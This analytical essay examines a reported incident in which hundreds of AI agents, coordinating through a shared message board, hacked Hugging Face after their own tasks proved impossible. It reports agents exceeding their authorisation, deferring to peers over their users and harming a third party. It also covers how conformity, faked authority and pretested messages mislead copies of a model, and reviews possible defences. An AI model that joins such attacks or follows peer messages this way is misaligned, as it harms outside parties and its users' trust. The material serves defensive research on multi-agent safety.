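The published totals allow a rough comparison of how often each model's agents joined the attack. Of 1,196 transcripts selected because the agent had used the main board, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, and 1,074 from the internal model. If 5 percent of the 700 attackers were Sol agents, about 35 of the 122 joined, or 29 percent, compared with about 62 percent for the internal model. Both models had access to the same messages, so a difference this large would suggest that training affected how agents responded to them. However, the 5 percent is approximate, and the Sol agents may have run at different times or with smaller budgets.

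A common cause does not explain when the agents joined the attack. They had been working on their broken tasks for hours or days, but most started attacking Hugging Face only after the break-in appeared on the board.

The third possibility is that agents deferred to what looked like an authorisation. One recruit wrote, "We should obey collective." The board was full of assignments, vetoes and orders to hold. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the main coordinator. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have taken the messages on the board for instructions.

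The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, and several had written that it was not. If these agents deferred to anyone, it was to their peers, and they knew the user had not approved. Only a quarter of the 100 joiners mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The remark "peers doing it" sounds more like conformity than obedience.

On this evidence, a common cause best explains why so many agents were ready to attack somebody, and the messages explain why they chose Hugging Face and attacked that morning. Mercier describes rumours before a riot in much the same way. Deference probably mattered for a minority. Nobody can estimate how much each factor contributed, because nearly all the agents the investigators studied had used the board, and there was no comparison group of agents that had equally broken tasks but never found it.

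### What the investigators could not examine

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained the internal model. Information about training is the most important evidence for assessing whether the agents' behaviour had a common cause.

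OpenAI could also delete any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased many others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Wijk and colleagues could read only selected parts of the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Both the figure of 700 attackers and the table of reasons depend on its classifications. The reasons are also less reliable because what a model writes before it acts may not be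 what caused the action.

Experiments could distinguish between the three explanations better than more reading could. Researchers would give fresh copies of the same model a simulated Hugging Face with a known way in, and vary the task and the messages.

| Test | Contagion predicts | Common cause predicts | Deference predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken task, no messages from other agents | Few attack | Most attack | Few attack |
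| Solvable task, same messages as in July | Most attack | Few attack | Most attack |
| Broken task, same messages, plus a notice that other agents have no authority | Most attack | Most attack | Few attack |

The Tencent researchers who modelled the incident in September ran a related experiment, but they used other models and wrote the harmful plans into the agents' histories themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can run these tests on the model behind most of the attacking agents, and OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted that model and blocked its own researchers from using it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but if it really was only half as likely to join the attack, testing it would tell us little about the internal model.

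## Whether the human argument carries over to AI agents, and what weakens a filter

The evolutionary argument for human vigilance has three premises: believing a falsehood hurts the person who believes it, speakers' interests often conflict with listeners', and listeners can remember liars and punish them. Mercier extends the argument to mass persuasion by adding a fourth premise, that people differ, so a message that fools one person will fail with most others. It is doubtful that all four hold for AI, since the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly identical. Agents may still screen messages well where a premise fails, but only if a developer trains them to or builds the screening into the software around them.

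### Who pays for a mistake

An agent has much less to lose from being fooled than a person does. A person who sends her savings to a fraudster loses them, but when an agent runs a malicious script, its user loses the files, and the agent's session ends as it would have anyway. The episode doesn't change the model's weights, so the next copy is just as easy to fool. Models do discount a rival's advice in some experiments, so *To trust or not to trust* (2025), which proposes a trust record for every agent in a team, is too sweeping when it says that agents don't apply the scepticism with which people vet information.

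The best reply is that training can do for agents what natural selection did for people. Developers lose customers if their agents fall for scams, so they have a reason to collect the failures and train the next model to avoid them. This takes months, whereas evolution takes many generations, so agents could end up with better filters than people. But training corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices. If the people rating an agent's work reward it for finishing quickly, and nobody discovers that it trusted a bad source, training may even make it more trusting.

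Agents also sometimes behave as if they had something to lose. During the July attack, agents hesitated when others asked them to ruin their own tasks, but they seldom held back when the damage fell on Hugging Face. An agent that protects its own interests well may therefore do little to protect anyone else's.

### Copies that share interests

Michaelian quotes Sperber and colleagues, who argue that we need vigilance because other people's interests rarely coincide exactly with our own. Two copies of a model working for the same user have much more closely aligned interests than two people do. They may even count each other as the same self. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models protected whatever attribute they identified with. If that attribute is a set of weights or an objective, many copies can share it.

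Suppose that 99 percent of the messages between such copies are honest. The other values can stay as they were in the human example: a hostile message does three times as much harm as an honest one does good, a vigilant recipient accepts 95 percent of honest messages and 40 percent of hostile ones, and each check costs 0.05. Per message, the payoff inequality then compares:

harm avoided by checking = 0.01 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.018

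cost of checking = 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 ≈ 0.10

The expected loss from checking is more than five times the expected gain. A developer who trained these agents for the best average performance would therefore get agents that believe each other without checking, even when a rare message is hostile. Such a message could come from a copy that had read a poisoned web page. An agent that reads 100 messages has a 63 percent chance of meeting at least one hostile one. Wu and colleagues at Tencent make a similar point about harmful plans that agents think of themselves. These may be rare in any one decision, but they have many chances to arise in a large population.

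The results of these illustrative calculations depend on the values chosen. If the other values stay the same, checking becomes worthwhile once a hostile message does about 17 times as much harm as an honest one does good. A request to delete a user's files could easily do that much harm, unlike a bad suggestion about the wording of a heading. So agents that share interests can reasonably accept most messages unchecked and still examine the dangerous requests.

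A narrow check also loses less than general suspicion does. If it rejects only 1 percent of honest messages and running it subtracts another 0.005, the total loss falls to about 0.015, less than the 0.018 it gains. A rule against messages that ask the recipient to do something and pass the request on may come close to these figures, because few ordinary messages contain such a request.

Shared interests can also be a reason to check more. Suppose a goal spreads with R = 0.9, just below the spread threshold. One agent that accepts it starts a chain that reaches ten agents on average, including itself (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10). If each suffers the same harm, the harm avoided by checking rises from 0.018 to 0.18, nearly twice the loss from checking. This assumes that useful messages don't spread in the same way. An agent that cared about its copies would therefore check, even though the harm to its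 own task wouldn't be enough to justify it.

Agents often work for people whose interests conflict, as when one agent buys a car and another sells it. In such cases the human premise holds, and the example of the copies doesn't apply. A model trained mostly with cooperative colleagues risks trusting strangers just as much.

### Remembering and punishing senders

People can refuse to deal with someone who lied to them last year, but an agent whose context has been wiped can do so only if it kept a note. In the conformity experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, every agent got a new random name at each step, so no agent could learn which others to distrust. Outside experiments, the owner of an agent with a bad reputation can often open a new account.

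This removes the deterrent that Sperber thought kept speakers honest. If a liar can discard an account without losing anything, getting caught doesn't hurt him, and he gains from lying even if very few recipients believe him.

On the other hand, software can remember sources far better than people do. Suppose the program that Robinson and colleagues built around their agents follows advice only when its trust score for the adviser, which starts at 0.5, exceeds 0.7. Suppose also that the agent rates every suggestion from an honest adviser at 0.54, about the average in their experiments. By the program's formula, the adviser's score rises to 0.57, 0.64, 0.70 (just under the threshold) and then 0.75, so the agent benefits from the adviser from the fourth suggestion on. If the program reset the score after each suggestion, the score would never exceed 0.57, and the agent would ignore good advice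 indefinitely.

*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that even small models could be trained to judge their peers from past interactions, but accuracy fell sharply when a model trusted the wrong peer. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tests a similar defence, which instructs agents to follow the peers with the best records instead of the majority. Both methods give a deceiver a reason to build up a good record by being honest and then use it for one large lie, as confidence tricksters do.

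Designers could also create penalties. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points to rules from economics that, under certain assumptions, make honest reporting a sender's best choice. For example, every sender might have to leave a deposit that it forfeits when a recipient catches it lying. If recipients accept 5 percent of lies, a deposit worth 6 percent of the possible gain would make lying unprofitable on average, compared with the two-thirds needed if they accept 40 percent.

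Penalties deter liars but are less useful against goal contagion, because an agent that has adopted a goal may pass it on sincerely. The agents that recruited others for risky experiments in July believed in the scorer they feared, so threatening to punish lies would not have stopped them.

### When every recipient is the same

A fraudster who writes to a thousand people has to find the few who will believe him. But copies of one AI model tend to respond alike in the same situation, so he can test messages on his own copy first. If he tests 60 independent variants of a message, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. In this simple example, a variant that works on his copy also works on every other copy in the same situation.

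The difference from a human audience becomes clearer with 1,000 recipients.

| Recipients | A typical message persuades | The best of 60 messages persuades |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who differ, each with a 5% chance of accepting | 50 | about 66 |
| 1,000 identical copies | usually none | usually all 1,000 |

Testing messages helps a sender only a little when recipients differ, because a message that suits one person doesn't suit the next. But if recipients are identical, testing almost entirely determines whether the sender succeeds. A low acceptance rate for random messages in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that recipients will resist real senders who can choose their messages.

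The calculation exaggerates the danger to real agents. Copies of a model don't always respond alike, because their contexts differ and their replies are partly random. Even the refined messages in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues converted only about half of the agents they reached. Variants of a message also seldom succeed or fail independently. All 150 messages that the researchers tried against warned agents failed to spread. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of spreading, the probability of that result would be only about 1 in 2,000. Either the chance was much lower, or the messages kept failing for the same reason.

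Agreement among similar recipients is also weak evidence that they are right. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree only a third of the time on a question with three equally likely wrong answers. Copies of a single model probably share even more mistakes, so a user learns less when five copies approve a plan than when five people with different training do.

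Being copies of the same model also makes agents easier to protect. A developer can put a warning in every agent's instructions overnight, or retrain the model and replace every copy, whereas a health campaign has to convince people one at a time. A message that took the sender 60 attempts to find may then be useless everywhere. But defenders have to discover the message first, and the July attack drew in most of the agents on the board within a day.

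### Conditions that weaken a filter

The human cases and the agent experiments suggest eight conditions that weaken screening. The human and agent versions of a condition are often only loosely similar. The last column gives the kind of evidence available for agents.

| Condition | In people | In agents | Evidence in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from other sources | Jonestown, where Jim Jones controlled the news | Another agent's messages are almost the only thing in the context | Conjecture |
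| Apparent majority | Asch's students, who agreed with a wrong group | Most other agents seem to hold a view | Experiments |
| Trusted or unverifiable identity | Recruiters who hid the Unification Church's name | A stranger's message looks like a colleague's or an order | Experiments |
| No memory of past senders | Dealing with strangers | Wiped contexts and new accounts | Indirect |
| Editable instructions | Schooling that shapes how a child judges later messages | An agent can write a new goal into its own instruction file | A comparison, without random assignment |
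| No task of one's own | Converts who had just moved or lost a job | An empty instruction file and nothing to do | Experiments |
| Harm presented as benefit | A church that first offered practical help | File deletion described as maintenance | Mostly observation |
| Optimisation against the filter | Advertisers who test slogans | Automatic testing of many messages on a copy | Experiments |

Isolation plausibly weakens an agent's filter, but nobody has tested its effect separately. Goals spread in the chain of meetings, where agents had little else to read, but not on the simulated Moltbook, which was full of other posts. The agents on Moltbook also distrusted strangers more, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra reading helped them resist.

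Being in a group does not by itself protect an agent from persuasion. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. When one of them kept arguing for a false answer, 45 percent of the others adopted it, compared with under 1 percent when nobody did. With three such agents, the share rose to about 60 percent. Groups of ten were not significantly more robust than a single agent. The effect was also hard to detect from the discussion, because agents that privately gave the false answer hedged or ignored the false claim in 58 percent of their turns.

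In that experiment, one persistent voice was enough, without a majority. When agents follow the majority, they can see only how many others appear to agree. De Marzo and colleagues note that a minority can look larger by posting more often or running extra accounts. They calculate that for some opinions, stubborn agents making up less than a tenth of a group could tip the group. An attacker could even invent the other agents, since the model is given only a list of their supposed opinions.

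A majority's influence on a model also depends on who is in the majority. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 openly available models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. Some participants belonged to the model's own group, which was either a real group, such as AI systems, or just a label, "Group Blue". For comparison, the paper cites a 1990 experiment in which Dominic Abrams and colleagues tested people in a similar way.

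| Who gave the wrong answer | People who adopted it | Models that adopted it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 32% | 13.3% |
| Members of their own group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Members of another group | 8% | 7.6% |

Models conformed less than people and favoured their own group less strongly. But a single dissenter, which helps people resist a majority, could make models conform more. When an outsider gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, conformity rose to 21.4 percent. Asking models to reason before answering cut conformity to a majority with no group label from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, and removed most of the effect of the labels.

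Claims of authority can be as easy to fake as group labels. In transcripts that Robinson and colleagues quote, one agent reasoned during the July attack that it should not do unauthorised harm to Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with an invented six-minute deadline. The first agent took this for an authorisation and ran the code. It had no way to check who had the right to give such an order, and the deadline discouraged it from looking for one. A customer being rushed by a phone scammer who claims to be from their bank is in much the same position.

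Neutral claims can mislead AI agents more often than authoritative ones. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026), researchers planted false claims in the material that five agents searched. Claims in the neutral style of a news agency shifted the agents' answers 55 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for a professorial style and 37 percent for rumours. The researchers think that training has taught agents to distrust obvious persuasion but not plain statements.

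The message that got agents to delete a user's files used a similar disguise, claiming that the previous user of a shared machine had left a mess and that none of the files belonged there. Papadopoulos and colleagues' search process found such justifications for all four successful actions, but the researchers didn't test the same requests without the justifications. For ideologies, they did remove the mystical language about resonance and consciousness that many messages contained. Harmful ideologies then spread less well on average, perhaps because the language had made them look less like harmful requests.

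Optimising a message makes the other weaknesses easier to exploit. For the team experiments, a language model rewrote the messages for about nine generations, and the researchers tested each new version four times and kept the best. Human persuaders also learn from failure, as the coached debaters did, but they need new listeners for every trial, and some of those listeners will warn others. A sender with his own copy of a model can try thousands of messages on it in private.

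### What strengthens a filter

Warnings have the best experimental support, but their wording matters. Robinson and colleagues told agents that a suggestion might be helpful or manipulative. The warning recovered 28 percentage points of success in web navigation and 25 in shopping, but less than one point in the code tasks. The agents could see that the advice might be bad but still had to find the flaw. The warning against self-spreading goals was easier to follow, since a request to pass something on is easy to recognise.

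A warned agent can also pass its caution on. After talking to a warned agent, a convert rewrote its instruction file to say that its own files could be compromised. *Cowpox* (2025) uses a cure that spreads between agents to counter attacks on their stored material. In simulations with 128 to 512 agents, the cure formed a barrier that kept some agents from infection, though the share protected seemed to fall as the group grew. A cure would be harder to spread by persuasion, because an agent that strictly obeyed the warning would refuse any message that asked to be passed on, including the cure.

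Mixing models from different developers could stop a message that works on only one of them. If a goal spreads with R = 2.5 among identical agents, then in a mixed network where only a fifth of agents use the vulnerable model and contacts are random, R falls to 0.5 and the goal dies out. It is a conjecture that real networks would behave this way, and some evidence suggests that it is too optimistic. The planted actions that Papadopoulos and colleagues developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash as well. Soffer and colleagues' results also point to a risk that a model will ignore a correct warning because it comes from another company's model.

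Variety within a detector has helped in at least one experiment. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), agents looked for infection by simulating conversations between several characters. On a 100-point measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the detector scored 27 when the characters were identical and over 85 when they differed. Each character was a set of instructions to a model, so the result doesn't show that mixing different models would help.

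Provenance, a record of where a claim came from and who has repeated it, would help agents tell whether ten reports come from ten witnesses or from one witness whom nine others repeated. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that current systems have no standard way to check whether a source is independent, or whether an agent should pass a new belief on. Some models already give less weight to repeated reports when the text makes the repetition clear, so they could probably use such a record. Nobody has yet shown that keeping one stops a goal from spreading between agents. The record would also need protection from forgery, because a deceiver could otherwise invent independent witnesses.

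In experiments, giving agents work slowed the spread of goals between them, mainly because busy agents forgot to pass the goals on. Work gives little protection against a message that needs to succeed only once, such as an instruction to delete files. It may also protect agents only if they can complete it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks too, but many were impossible, which gave the agents a reason to listen to anyone who offered another way to finish.
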